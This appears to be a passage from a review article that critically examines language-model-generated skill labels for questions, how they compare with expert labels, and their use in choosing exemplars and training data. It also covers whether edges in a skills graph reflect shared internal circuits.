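A skill label can be correct even if it differs from an expert's. *Automated Generation and Tagging of Knowledge Components from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Moore, Schmucker and colleagues, 2024) examined questions where the model's label differed from the human label. For one chemistry question, the human label was "Use Gay Lussac's law" and the model's was "Understand gas pressure-temperature relationship". Gay-Lussac's law describes that relationship, so the labels differ only in wording. The researchers asked three experts in each field to choose between the two labels in such pairs. According to *KCluster* (Wei, Carvalho and Stamper, 2025), most of the experts preferred the model's label on more than 60% of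 the questions.

A better test compares how the model and the expert group the questions, whatever names they give the groups. For every pair of questions, it checks whether both put the pair under one label or both keep the two apart. The adjusted Rand index combines these comparisons into a score, which is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for perfect agreement. Wei and colleagues had Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, name the concept behind each question. Its groups scored 0.65 against the experts' groups on 10,701 school science questions, and 0.28 on 630 questions from a graduate course about designing online teaching.

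The science questions may be easier to group. Two of the published examples ask "Which is the most flexible?" and differ only in the objects listed, so a model could group them by their wording. On the graduate course, Phi-2 mostly split the experts' groups into smaller ones, producing 371 labels to the experts' 101. It split one expert skill into five labels, including "a difficulty factors assessment" and "Difficulty Factors Assessment".

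### Agreement between models

Didolkar and colleagues print the labels that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral gave to the same three problems. No two models gave any problem the same label. For a problem about how many different positive integers are differences between two numbers from 1 to 16, the labels were `counting_and_subtraction`, `counting_and_probability` and `counting`. These labels are compatible, though some are more informative than others. For a problem about a number whose digits increase from left to right, GPT-4 chose `combinatorics_and_number_theory`, GPT-3.5 chose `number_theory`, and Mixtral chose `order_of_operations`, which looks wrong.

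GPT-4 can also misuse the label `order_of_operations`, which normally refers to rules such as multiplying before adding. In the example published with the labeling prompt, GPT-4 gives this label to a problem about printing brochures because the problem "involves many steps".

Moayeri and colleagues gave GPT-4o's prompt to three other models and compared the skills they listed. To allow for differences in wording, they counted two skills as a match if the embeddings of their names had a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. The lists overlapped a good deal, but the models agreed more when they only had to judge whether a given skill was relevant, with agreement above 90%. Recognising a suitable skill seems to be easier than coming up with the same list. The comparison was between different models, so it doesn't show how often one model would repeat its own labels.

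The number of skills a model lists also depends on the wording of the request. GPT-4o gave 6.3 skills on average when researchers asked it to list the skills a question needs, and 10.0 when they asked it to solve the question and name the skills at each step. Experts or other models have to agree on what counts as one skill before they can check whether a list is complete.

### Twenty names for fewer skills

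The near-duplicates in the published GSM8K list make it a good test case. Of its 20 names, eight form pairs that differ only in a plural, a conjunction or the order of the words:

- `percentage_calculation` and `percentage_calculations`
- `multiplication_and_addition` and `addition_and_multiplication`
- `addition_and_subtraction` and `addition_subtraction`
- `multiplication_and_subtraction` and `subtraction_multiplication`

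That leaves at most 16 distinct skills. If `basic_arithmetic` is the same as `arithmetic_operations`, and `algebra` the same as `algebraic_reasoning`, it leaves 14.

The duplicates matter if we treat the list as a catalogue of GPT-4's skills. Suppose GPT-4 got 96% of the `percentage_calculation` problems right and 90% of the `percentage_calculations` ones. Both names describe the same skill, so the gap wouldn't show that GPT-4 is better at one skill than another. It would be due either to chance or to a difference between the two groups of problems that the names don't describe. The duplicates would also make a count of the skills a model has mastered misleading.

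Even if the duplicates were merged, the remaining names would overlap. Eleven of the 16 refer to arithmetic in general or to one or two of its four operations. A problem that needs one multiplication and one addition could reasonably go under `multiplication`, `addition`, `multiplication_and_addition`, `basic_arithmetic` or `arithmetic_operations`. GPT-4 has to assign one of these, and assigning a different one on another run would not be an error.

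### Predicting who gets what right

If experts disagree and names vary, we can ask instead whether the labels predict performance. Education researchers often use the additive factors model, in which the log-odds that student i answers question j correctly are

θ_i + Σ q_jk (β_k + γ_k T_ik),

where the sum runs over the skills k. Here θ_i is the student's general proficiency, and q_jk is 1 if the question has skill k and 0 otherwise. The numbers β_k and γ_k describe how easy the skill is and how fast students learn it, and T_ik counts how often the student has already practised it. Researchers fit the model to some questions and measure its error on others. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and giving every answer a probability of 50% has an error of 0.5.

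Wei and colleagues ran this test with 39 students on the graduate course:

| Labels | Number of labels | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| One label for everything | 1 | 0.4264 |
| A separate label for every step | 1,865 | 0.4273 |
| Experts' labels | 101 | 0.4236 |
| Phi-2's labels | 371 | 0.4295 |
| Phi-2's labels, grouped by similar wording | 101 | 0.4292 |
| KCluster | 114 | 0.4227 |

Phi-2's labels gave worse predictions than making no distinction between skills. This may be partly because many of the labels cover only a few questions, too few to estimate well how hard the next one will be. But that can't fully explain the result, because merging the labels into 101 groups, the number the experts used, hardly helped.

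KCluster, the researchers' own method, groups the questions instead of the labels. It asks how much more probable Phi-2 finds question s when question t comes before it, and averages this over both orders:

½ [log P(s | t) − log P(s) + log P(t | s) − log P(t)].

Questions with high scores go into one group, named with the label of its most central question. Predictions based on these groups were about as accurate as those based on the experts' groups. The test doesn't measure whether the names are correct, because calling a group "KC-15" would give exactly the same error.

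The differences are all small: even KCluster's squared error is less than 2% below that of a single label, so most of what the model can predict comes from the students' general proficiency. The ranking also depends on the measure. Phi-2's 371 labels ranked first by AIC, which measures fit to the answers used to fit the model and mildly penalises extra parameters, but the experts' labels ranked first by BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. Only the error on held-out questions tests whether a label applies to new problems.

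Skill labels can look reasonable and still fail to predict students' scores. *Analyzing the Difficulty of Programming Assignments with Interpretable Knowledge Component Metrics* (2026) reports that students scored lower on assignments with more skills, whether an instructor or a model had labeled them. A stricter test is whether the labels predict how scores change when assignments are revised. In one introductory course, removing skills from assignments was associated with better scores, but only under labels not written by a model. The researchers suspect that the model-written skills were at the wrong level of detail.

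### Slicing test results by skill

Moayeri and colleagues grouped questions that share a skill into a "slice" and measured each language model's accuracy on it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were within 0.4 points of one another in overall accuracy, but Gemini was 18 points more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19 points less accurate at applying constitutional law.

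These are the most striking of several hundred slices, some with only about 100 questions. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will score below 61% or above 79% about one time in twenty, so some large gaps would appear by chance. The researchers therefore checked whether each model's accuracy on a skill was similar in other tests. They compared its accuracy on slices of MMLU Pro, which is text-only, with its accuracy on the same skills in tests that include images. The correlation was at least 0.79 for all three models.

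A skill that was hard for a model in one test tended to be hard in the other, which is good evidence that the slices are not just noise. It is weaker evidence that the skill names are at the right level of detail. The average question has about 15 names attached, so the slices share many questions and are far from independent. A much coarser division into subjects, such as law and chemistry, might give results that are just as consistent between the two tests.

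### Acting on the labels

Labels can also be judged by what one can do with them. On MATH, the advantage of GPT-4's labels over GPT-3.5's for choosing exemplars varied a lot by topic:

| Topic | Topic only | GPT-3.5's labels | GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 67.9% | 69.4% | 73.1% |
| Number theory | 47.0% | 46.3% | 51.1% |
| Pre-algebra | 71.2% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Precalculus | 31.1% | 33.7% | 33.7% |

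GPT-4's finer labels helped most in algebra and number theory, and not at all in pre-algebra and precalculus. In number theory, GPT-3.5's labels helped no more than the topic alone. A label's usefulness also depends on the model that uses it, since the skill-matched exemplars in He and colleagues' work helped small models only on questions that were difficult for them.

Moayeri and colleagues used their skill labels to choose a model for each question. They looked up the question's skills, calculated each model's accuracy on those skills from all the other questions, and sent the question to the model that did best on them, giving rarer skills more weight. Their published results imply an overall accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 68.1% for the best single model.

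About half of this gain doesn't require skill labels, since using the best model for each of the 12 benchmarks would have given 69.6%. This comparison slightly favors choosing by benchmark, because it picks the best models using the same questions it scores them on. The other 1.4 points are better evidence for the labels. But choosing models by skill label is less useful in practice than it seems, because GPT-4o has to write a full solution to each question before a model can be chosen to answer it.

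### How fine should a skill be?

There may be no correct level of detail for a skill label. Any skill can be split further, which Moayeri and colleagues give as a reason to doubt that a complete list of skills is possible. They had GPT-4o give each skill several names, from broad to specific, such as "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". In a sample of about 1,200 questions, half of the resulting skills applied to fewer than ten questions in the whole collection. A name that specific may describe a question well, but ten answers are too few to measure a model's accuracy.

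One can choose a level by prediction. Wang, Lin and Koedinger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components*, had GPT-4o-mini label 646 questions from the same graduate course, which produced 569 labels. They then merged labels whose embeddings were more similar than a threshold:

| Labels | Number of labels | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, unmerged | 569 | 0.4285 |
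| Merged at 0.9 | 511 | 0.4264 |
| Merged at 0.8 | 428 | 0.4259 |
| Merged at 0.7 | 273 | 0.4270 |
| Experts' labels | 101 | 0.4206 |

Merging similar labels helped up to a point, but further merging combined labels that were better kept apart. For example, two labels about random assignment differed only in the phrase "in experimental design" and had a similarity of 0.88, so a threshold of 0.8 merges them and 0.9 does not. The experts' labels were fewer and better than any of the merged ones, so adjusting the threshold could not fix the other problems with the model's groups.

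The best level of detail for a label also depends on its purpose, which is why Didolkar and colleagues went back to their original 500 skill names for other sets of word problems. Narrow labels give closer matches when the pool of solved problems is large, but a small pool may contain no examples unless the label is broad.

### Several skills, or several solutions

A single label is incomplete when a problem needs several skills, as the problem about the hexagon's diagonals does. Listing all the skills solves this but makes mistakes harder to interpret. If a model fails many questions that involve reading a chart, it may be getting the arithmetic that usually follows wrong.

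Moayeri and colleagues tried to isolate skills by turning single steps of a solution into questions. For example, a step that identifies the notes in a longer problem about musical scales could become "What are the notes?" They tested 60 skills, asking each question five times and counting how often a model contradicted itself. Models contradicted themselves more on skills where they had low accuracy on the questions labeled with that skill (a correlation of −0.675). This supports the labels, although the test counts a model as consistent even if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

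Labels are even harder to check when a problem can be solved in more than one way. Suppose a farm has 20 animals, all chickens and cows, with 56 legs between them. One can solve two linear equations. Or one can suppose that all 20 are chickens, which gives 40 legs. Each cow adds two more, so the missing 16 legs mean 8 cows. `linear_equations` is a correct label for the first solution and `subtraction_and_division` for the second. *Automate Knowledge Concept Tagging on Math Questions with LLMs* (2024) points out that assigning concepts to a question takes insight into how one solves it. Because this problem can be solved in two ways, an expert and a model could choose different labels and both be right.

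A list of skills doesn't show whether a problem needs all of them or any one of them. Suppose a language model applies each of two skills successfully 80% of the time, independently of the other. If the problem needs both, the model succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If either is enough, and the model can detect a failed attempt and try the other skill, it succeeds 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of the time. The additive factors model can't represent this difference because it adds up the listed skills' contributions the same way in both cases.

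### From a list of skills to an order

Even perfect labels would not show the order in which a model should learn the skills. For example, the GSM8K list does not show whether `subtraction` should come before `linear_equations`. One could ask GPT-4 for the order, but its answer would also need checking.

Scheines, Silver and Goldin's method for inferring prerequisites from test results needs a table of which questions require which skills, and many learners' answers to those questions. In simulations with 150 students, where most questions needed several skills and answers were marked only right or wrong, the method found between 74% and 90% of the true links and very few false ones. It was less reliable at identifying which of two linked skills is the prerequisite, and in the worst case recovered only 64.5% of the directions that such data can determine.

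They assumed that the table of skills was correct and haven't tested what happens when it contains errors, such as duplicate or missing skills. Applying the method to language models would also require many models, or many saved copies from different points in training, in place of the students. Most models learn from similar text, so two skills could go together only because the same web pages cover both, much as earlier schooling confounds pupils' results.

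Training experiments avoid this problem. A researcher could group examples by label, then run Chen and colleagues' test for an edge from `subtraction` to `linear_equations`. She should merge duplicate labels first. If `percentage_calculation` and `percentage_calculations` are random halves of one skill, each would count as a prerequisite of the other, because a tie counts as an edge.

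## Training data built from model-written skill labels and graphs

Testing every edge by training quickly becomes impractical as the number of skills grows. The 117 skills that GPT-4 listed for MATH form 6,786 pairs, and the pairwise method needs a training run for each. Developers who use model-written labels to choose or write training data have mostly either taken edges from sources that need less compute or used no edges.

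### Three sources of edges

Chen and colleagues measured the edges in their skill graph through training runs. A second method, co-occurrence, takes less compute and links two skills if the same text needs both. The third relies on judgement. A developer asks a model which skills depend on which, as in *CurLL*, or copies the order from a school syllabus.

A measured edge shows what training does to a model, while a co-occurrence edge shows which skills appear together in the texts. Many maths problems need both fractions and equation solving, so these skills get an edge whether or not practice with fractions makes equations easier to learn. Co-occurrence also has no direction, so it can't show which skill should come first. And it misses skills that help each other but rarely appear together, such as writing questions in English and in Spanish.

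A language model can judge that one skill is a prerequisite for another, but that order may be wrong for a model in training, as with the ones and tens digits in addition.

### Choosing maths texts by co-occurrence

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MASS*, use a co-occurrence graph to choose texts for continual pre-training on maths. Their method has five steps:

1. They draw 100,000 competition problems with solutions from a collection called NuminaMath. A model with 72 billion parameters lists up to ten skills for each problem, such as "factoring polynomials" or "solution verification".
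2. They merge names with very similar embeddings, which leaves 46,490 skills, and connect any two skills that occur in the same problem. This gives about 1.2 million edges.
3. They weight each skill by how often it occurs, and each edge by how often its two skills occur together.
4. They calculate how similar each candidate text is to each skill, by comparing the text's embedding with that of the closest reference problem that has the skill.
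5. They add to each skill's similarity the similarities of its neighbours in the graph, weighted by the edges, and sum the results over all skills. The texts with the highest totals go into the training set.

The researchers applied this to OpenWebMath (maths pages from the web), to a cleaned version of it, and to Jiuzhang3.0, a collection of synthetic problems with answers. They kept the top 30%, 60% and 70% of the tokens respectively. Then they trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on either the full data or the selection, repeating the selected texts so that both runs had the same number of tokens. These are the average scores on nine maths and reasoning tests:

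| Model | Texts | Full data | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | OpenWebMath | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| 1.1 billion | Cleaned OpenWebMath | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| 1.1 billion | Jiuzhang3.0 | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| 7 billion | OpenWebMath | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| 7 billion | Cleaned OpenWebMath | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| 7 billion | Jiuzhang3.0 | 61.4% | 65.5% |

The selection gave better results every time, with average gains of 3.3 to 5.9 points. The largest gain is less reliable because it depends heavily on one of the nine tests, a set of only 32 SAT maths questions. The larger model's score on that test rose from 56.2% to 81.2%, or eight more correct answers. Without that test, its average gain falls from 5.9 to 3.6 points.

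Models trained on the selection also needed fewer tokens to match the final score reached with the full data. Li and colleagues report a reduction of 50% to 70% in their abstract and 43% to 71% in their results. Neither range includes the computing needed to label the reference problems and score the texts.

### What the graph contributes

The researchers tested which parts of the method matter by removing either the edges or the skills' own weights and retraining the smaller model. The table also includes AutoDS, an earlier method that asks a language model whether a text shows mathematical intelligence and would be useful for teaching.

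| Texts chosen by | Cleaned OpenWebMath | Jiuzhang3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 23.6% | 36.4% |
| AutoDS | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| MASS without edges | 24.1% | 37.2% |
| MASS without skill weights | 26.5% | 39.6% |
| MASS | 26.9% | 40.8% |

Without the edges in its skill graph, MASS loses more than four fifths of its gain and does worse than AutoDS. Li and colleagues report a drop of 2.1 points on Jiuzhang3.0, but their averages give 3.6. The loss from removing edges looks like strong evidence that the relations between skills matter.

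But the scoring formula rules that out. Let s_k(x) be the similarity of text x to skill k, A_jk the weight of the edge between skills j and k, and A_kk the weight of skill k itself. The score of the text is

Σ_j Σ_k A_jk s_k(x) = Σ_k w_k s_k(x), where w_k = Σ_j A_jk.

The edges affect the score only through w_k, the total weight attached to skill k. Randomly rewiring the graph would not change any text's score as long as every skill kept its total. We therefore know the result of the scrambled-graph control for this method without training anything.

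A text that needs two connected skills gets no bonus for the connection, although Li and colleagues say that a text scores higher if it covers important combinations of skills. The ablation compares two ways of measuring a skill's importance, by how often it occurs or by how often it occurs alongside other skills. The second works better, but this could be due to how the skills are named, since a broad name like "equation solving" will occur alongside almost everything.

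The gain would also be similar if the labels merely helped to find better texts. The lowest-scoring texts that Li and colleagues print include a biography of the actor Leo McKern and an article about the sitcom *M\*A\*S\*H*, while the highest-scoring ones include a list of competition exercises. Removing texts unrelated to maths helps a model learn maths, whatever skills the exercises need.

A high-scoring text can also contain errors. The top-scoring text from Jiuzhang3.0 treats 12 as greater than 17 and concludes that thirteen remainders on division by 5 add up to 118. Since no remainder exceeds 4, the sum can't be more than 52.

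The comparison with AutoDS partly controls for quality, and MASS beat it by 1.2 to 2.5 points on the three collections. But AutoDS had no competition problems to compare the texts with. A better control would rank texts by similarity to the same 100,000 problems without using the skills. The closest baseline to this is DSIR, which resamples texts to match a target collection. MASS beat DSIR by 1.8 to 3.5 points, but DSIR compares texts by simple word features instead of embeddings.

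Another result suggests that much of the gain from selection comes from similarity to the reference problems. When the researchers compared texts with embeddings of the skill names instead of the reference problems, the average on Jiuzhang3.0 fell from 40.8% to 37.8%, only 1.4 points above no selection. On cleaned OpenWebMath, it fell by only 0.7 points. Jiuzhang3.0 consists of questions with answers, like the reference problems, so comparing its texts directly with those problems may work especially well.

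### A generated textbook in syllabus order

MASS does not address the order of skills. Chen and Yang (2024), in *Dynamic Skill Adaptation for Large Language Models*, put skills in order and generate new training data instead of selecting it. They take school skills and their grades from the website IXL and ask GPT-4 which simpler skills each complex one requires. The merged graph has 4,907 maths skills in 14 levels, from pre-kindergarten to pre-calculus, and 990 social studies skills in nine levels.

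For every skill, GPT-4 writes a textbook passage that refers back to the skill's prerequisites, explains the skill with examples and includes homework. It also writes exercises that each combine several randomly chosen skills, 3.8 on average. The maths material comes to only 4.5 million tokens. The researchers train a model on the textbook one level at a time, starting with the lowest, and then on the exercises.

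They change the exercises during training, based on the loss on each exercise over repeated passes and how it compares with the loss on exercises that contain deliberate errors. If the loss on an exercise stays at least that high and varies little, they assume its answer is wrong and delete the exercise. If an exercise is hard but probably correct, GPT-4 writes similar ones. If it is easy, GPT-4 combines it with another easy one to make a harder problem.

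These are the scores of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as Chen and Yang add one component at a time:

| Training | Pre-calculus | Social studies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 53.0% |
| Textbook | 5.2% | 63.5% |
| Textbook in graph order | 8.2% | 68.0% |
| Exercises added | 12.4% | 70.5% |
| Exercises updated during training | 16.5% | 72.8% |

The order accounts for 3.0 of the 15.7 points gained in pre-calculus, less than any other component. The updates account for 4.1, but they also supply new problems, so some of that gain may come from having more data. A control would add the same number of new problems without using the losses.

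Chen and Yang also tested the order apart from the content, which few other experiments on prerequisites have done. They trained three sizes of Llama 2 on the same textbook passages in five different orders and measured pre-calculus accuracy:

| Order of the textbook | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level to highest | 8.2% | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| Highest level to lowest | 3.2% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
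| Random (three orders) | 3.0–4.8% | 4.2–6.8% | 5.8–9.5% |

The school order won by a wide margin at every size, but it also ends with pre-calculus, the subject of the test. The reverse order starts with pre-calculus and ends with pre-kindergarten skills such as counting to 3, so the model may have forgotten much of the pre-calculus by the end. The random orders don't solve this, because few random orders end with pre-calculus. A fair test would keep pre-calculus last and shuffle the 13 levels before it.

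Recent practice probably isn't the whole explanation. Chen and Yang report that the smallest model's pre-calculus accuracy improved steadily as it moved up the levels, so the earlier material seems to have helped before the model reached pre-calculus. The order also helped in social studies, where the test drew on third-grade quizzes as well as the last level. But that is a single comparison, and it didn't test a reversed or scrambled order.

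Even if the order matters, a plain list of 14 levels might work as well as a graph with thousands of edges, because most of the sequence comes from school grades. Shuffling the skills within each level would test whether the graph's finer dependencies add anything.

The textbook also needs a control. We would expect the same jump from 0.8% to 5.2% if the skill list only ensured that GPT-4 covered a wide range of topics. One could test this by having GPT-4 write 4.5 million tokens of maths textbook from a list of chapter titles, or from no list.

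### Pairing skills at random

A developer who only wants varied data can combine skills at random, without a graph. *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park et al., 2024) uses this method to teach models to follow instructions. GPT-4-Turbo lists topics that users ask about and the skills each topic needs. The researchers then draw two skills and a type of request at random, and GPT-4-Turbo writes a request that needs both skills, along with a good answer. For example, combining "critical thinking and communication" with "literature and language skills" produced a request from an English teacher planning lessons on American literature. A list of 500 skills gives about 125,000 pairs.

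The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on only 4,000 examples and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares its answers with those of a reference model. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 42.8%, compared with 22.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

Pairing skills contributed very little. With 1,000 examples, Mistral 7B had a win rate of 38.3% whether each example used one skill or two. If combining skills were important, one-skill examples should have led to a clearly lower win rate.

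It is harder to tell whether the labels themselves matter. For a closer comparison, Kaur and colleagues extracted skills from Alpaca, the collection of 52,000 instructions, and generated new examples from those. These are Mistral 7B's results with 1,000 examples of each kind, when the same model wrote the answers for both:

| Writer of the answers | Alpaca's longest examples | Examples from Alpaca's skills |
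|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 10.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 19.6% | 27.5% |

Without this control, the comparison would have been 10.1% against 27.5%, a gap of 17.4 points. Using GPT-4-Turbo for both datasets reduces the gap to 7.9 points, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from using a better model to write the data. The remaining gap depends on the correction for length, since Alpaca was slightly ahead in the raw win rates, with 35.2% against 33.9%.

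GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the requests in the new examples, while an older model wrote those in Alpaca. The gap could therefore reflect better requests that GPT-4-Turbo would have written even without skill labels. A stricter control would have GPT-4-Turbo write both requests and answers from a list of topics that names no skills. If the resulting data worked just as well, the labels would be one of many ways to keep a model from repeating the same request.

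Answer quality can matter more than skills. Kaur and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers with deliberately sloppy ones and left the requests unchanged. The win rate fell from 31.6% to 0.8% for the examples based on Alpaca's skills, and from 36.2% to 24.6% for the main method. They credit most of their success to the uniformly high quality of the data.

### Pairs as a test of difficulty

Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, also paired skills, but from the list for MATH. They used the resulting problems as a test set and as exemplars, not as training data. A model checked that the two skills were different enough, wrote a problem that needed both, tried to solve it while looking for flaws, and checked it against a list of criteria. Graduate students then screened the problems and kept 210, of which they had edited 130, sometimes to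 make them harder.

Every model scored lower on these problems than on MATH, and most models' scores were close to the square of their MATH scores. GPT-4o scored 77.5% on MATH and 60.3% on the new problems, and 0.775² is 0.601. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a model applies skill i successfully with probability s_i, it solves a new problem that needs skills i and j with probability s_i · s_j. Over randomly chosen pairs, the average of these products is the square of the average s_i.

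This is limited evidence that the labels describe separate skills, because many MATH problems need several, like the one about the hexagon's diagonals. The students also looked for problems that models got wrong, which would lower the scores regardless of the number of skills. Any set of harder problems gives a curve below the diagonal, so a rough match to a square isn't very surprising. Some models' scores were also far from the square. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.4% instead of the predicted 48.8%, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 63.4% instead of 52.9%. A useful control would put problems written from a single skill through the same checks and edits. If their scores also fell near the square, pairing skills would not be the reason for the match.

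Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 60.2% on MATH questions when given skill-matched exemplars from the new problems, and 53.4% when given skill-matched exemplars from MATH itself. The new exemplars may only have lowered its score less, since it scored 62.1% on the full MATH test without any exemplars. GPT-4o did about equally well with either set.

### Training on the skills a model lacks

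None of these methods accounts for which skills a particular model is missing. AdaptMI+ had already used missing skills to choose exemplars, and *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to training. A small model, the student, answers 1,000 held-out MATH problems, and a reward model identifies about 500 that the student answered poorly. GPT-4o-mini, the teacher, reads those answers and lists two or three skills missing from each. The researchers then either select MATH training problems labeled with the missing skills or have the teacher write new ones.

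One student model had to find the value of k for which a circle through the foci of an ellipse touches it at two points. The model handled the ellipse well and reached an equation whose solution is k = 2, but it simplified the equation incorrectly and concluded that any k would work. The teacher model labeled the missing skill as solving equations. A method that looks for similar problems would supply more ellipse problems, which wouldn't address this error.

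He and colleagues built exactly that alternative as a control. It starts from the same difficult problems but selects the training problems with the closest embeddings, or has the teacher write new problems based on those. All the sets below contain 9,500 problems with solutions. These are the scores on 4,000 other MATH problems:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 55.8% |
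| All training problems, with rewritten solutions | 45.2% | 56.6% |
| Selected by embedding | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| Selected by missing skill | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| Written from similar problems | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| Written for missing skills | 50.2% | 59.4% |

The comparison with selection by embedding is the best control in this group of studies. If the labels only improved the quality of the data, selection by embedding should have done equally well, because both methods choose from the same problems and use solutions from the same sources. The labels added another 5.5 points on Llama, far too many to be chance on 4,000 problems, but only 0.9 on Qwen, which could well be chance.

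It is less clear whether the comparison controls for variety. He et al. state that both selections contain about 4,000 different problems. But choosing five similar problems for each of 500 difficult ones gives at most 2,500, whereas choosing five for each of the two or three skills missing per difficult problem gives 5,000 or more before removing repeats. If the embedding selection was smaller, some of the labels' advantage could come from a wider range of problems. Keeping the skill-based method but choosing the skills at random would be an easy way to check.

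The advantage also changed with later training. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the lead over selection by embedding fell from 5.5 to 1.8 points for Llama and rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points for Qwen. Selection by skill label stayed ahead in both cases, but the lead varied too much to rely on any one of these numbers.

The student models mostly lacked the same skills, and basic algebra was near the top of the list for all of them. Perhaps small models need more algebra than MATH's training set provides. If so, a developer could skip diagnosing each model. Training Llama on the skills Qwen lacks, and Qwen on the skills Llama lacks, would show how much the individual diagnosis helps.

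He and colleagues leave open whether the missing skills correspond to particular circuits inside the student, and their result doesn't depend on it.

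## Whether an edge in a skills graph reflects shared internal machinery

An edge from A to B describes what happened in training. It is tempting to read it as a fact about the finished model as well, and to suppose that the model does B with machinery it built for A. The argument for this reading has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on A makes B cheaper to learn.
2. The best explanation is that learning A builds components that B then uses.
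3. So B depends on A inside the model.

Four mixtures beat training on the target alone, which is good evidence that training on one skill can reduce the training needed to learn another. The claim that shared components best explain this needs much more support, because training on A can help with B in several other ways. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't quite follow that the trained model uses the same components for both skills. A model might use A's components while it learns B, then develop a separate way of doing B and stop using them.

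### Other ways one skill can help another

A and B might share a vocabulary or a format. Spanish answers contain Spanish words, and English questions have the form of questions, so training on either could lower the loss on Spanish questions without giving the model any new machinery for asking them. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), models were trained on one language and then another. Their preference for grammatical rules that follow sentence structure carried over when the two languages shared a vocabulary, but hardly at all when they shared none.

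This result doesn't exclude shared machinery, though. A model may need some familiar words before it can apply old machinery to new text. When the researchers trained on English twice with only a small shared vocabulary, transfer was at first as weak as with no shared words, but it later caught up with transfer with a fully shared vocabulary.

A model might also learn the answer format early. The LEGO model that trained on skill 4 alone seems to have learned little more than that every answer is 0 or 1. But the 35.9% saving on skill 3 was for reaching a loss of 0.01, and a model that knows only the format would have a much higher loss.

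The gradients of A and B may also point in similar directions even though the skills share no reasoning. Suppose the right answer is "yes" 80% of the time in two unrelated yes-or-no tasks. Training on either task makes the model more likely to answer "yes", which can lower its loss on both from 0.69 (pure guessing) to 0.50. A skills graph would then have edges between the two tasks in both directions, although the model would still be unable to do either one.

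Finally, varied data might keep the model from memorising a small set of examples. This explanation fits the Spanish result poorly, because there were enough Spanish questions to avoid repeats. It could still explain the stance detection result, since Chen and colleagues did not report a control with unrelated data mixed in.

A shared format or similar gradients would explain some edges much better than others. Either can easily produce the edges in the real-text graphs, which all come from the single-skill method. Alpaca's almost complete graph looks like a case of shared format.

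The four mixtures are harder to explain without shared machinery, because training on them worked better than an equal amount of training on the target alone. Spanish questions already teach a model their vocabulary and format. If vocabulary and format explain the gain, the added data must teach them better than the Spanish questions do, perhaps by covering more Spanish words. The same problem arises for the ones digit, but shared machinery doesn't explain that result well either, because only the tens digit depends on a carry.

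Of the four, LEGO is the best case for shared machinery. To find the third letter in a chain, a model presumably has to look up several letters in turn, and questions about the first letter give it direct practice at a single lookup. But easier questions could also help by moving the parameters away from a region where the model can only guess. Chen and colleagues measured only the losses, which don't distinguish these explanations.

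### What direct evidence would look like

Researchers who study the inside of a model look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process the information at each token separately. To see whether a component matters, researchers disable it, for example by replacing its output with zero or its average, and measure how much the model's answers change.

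Three findings would support the step from transfer to mechanism:

- Disabling the components for A makes the model fail at B, while unrelated skills survive.
- Those components existed before the model learned B.
- Across many pairs of skills, the overlap between their components predicts the transfer measured in training.

Unrelated skills have to survive the damage to A, because damaging almost any important part of a model will make it worse at B. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) gives an example of selective damage. It trained a model to transform sentences and found heads that the model used for particular grammatical relations, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. For many of the relations tested, masking a relation's heads lowered accuracy on that relation, while masking random heads or heads for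 other relations had very little effect. A test of prerequisites would mask the heads used for A and measure accuracy on B and on unrelated skills.

If B survives damage to the most obvious heads for A, that is weaker evidence against dependence than it seems, because B could still rely on the result of A's computation. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) examined heads that attend from a verb to its subject. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to a different noun, the model's predictions still agreed better with the real subject, because the information had reached the prediction by another route.

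### Simple skills inside complex ones

Induction is a good skill to test because we have a clear reason to expect it to include a simpler skill. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", a model with this skill predicts "B". To do so, it needs information at the position of the first "B" about which token came before, so induction should include the skill of reading the previous token. In-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, should include both induction and previous-token reading.

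In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for these skills in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. They divided each layer into 29 parts. For each text, they then removed connections between the parts one by one, restoring any whose removal changed the model's top prediction. They did the same with two altered versions of the text, one in which the skill wasn't needed and one that kept only the last token. A skill's paths are the chains of connections that often survived for the original text but for neither altered version.

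The table shows how much the paths of different skills overlap and gives the results of three earlier methods that search for individual connections. It also includes the skill of comparing two numbers, which should need the previous token but neither of the other skills.

| Skills compared | Path-level method | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and previous token | 0.74 | 0.05–0.19 |
| In-context learning and previous token | 0.81 | 0.05–0.14 |
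| In-context learning and induction | 0.63 | 0.17–0.18 |
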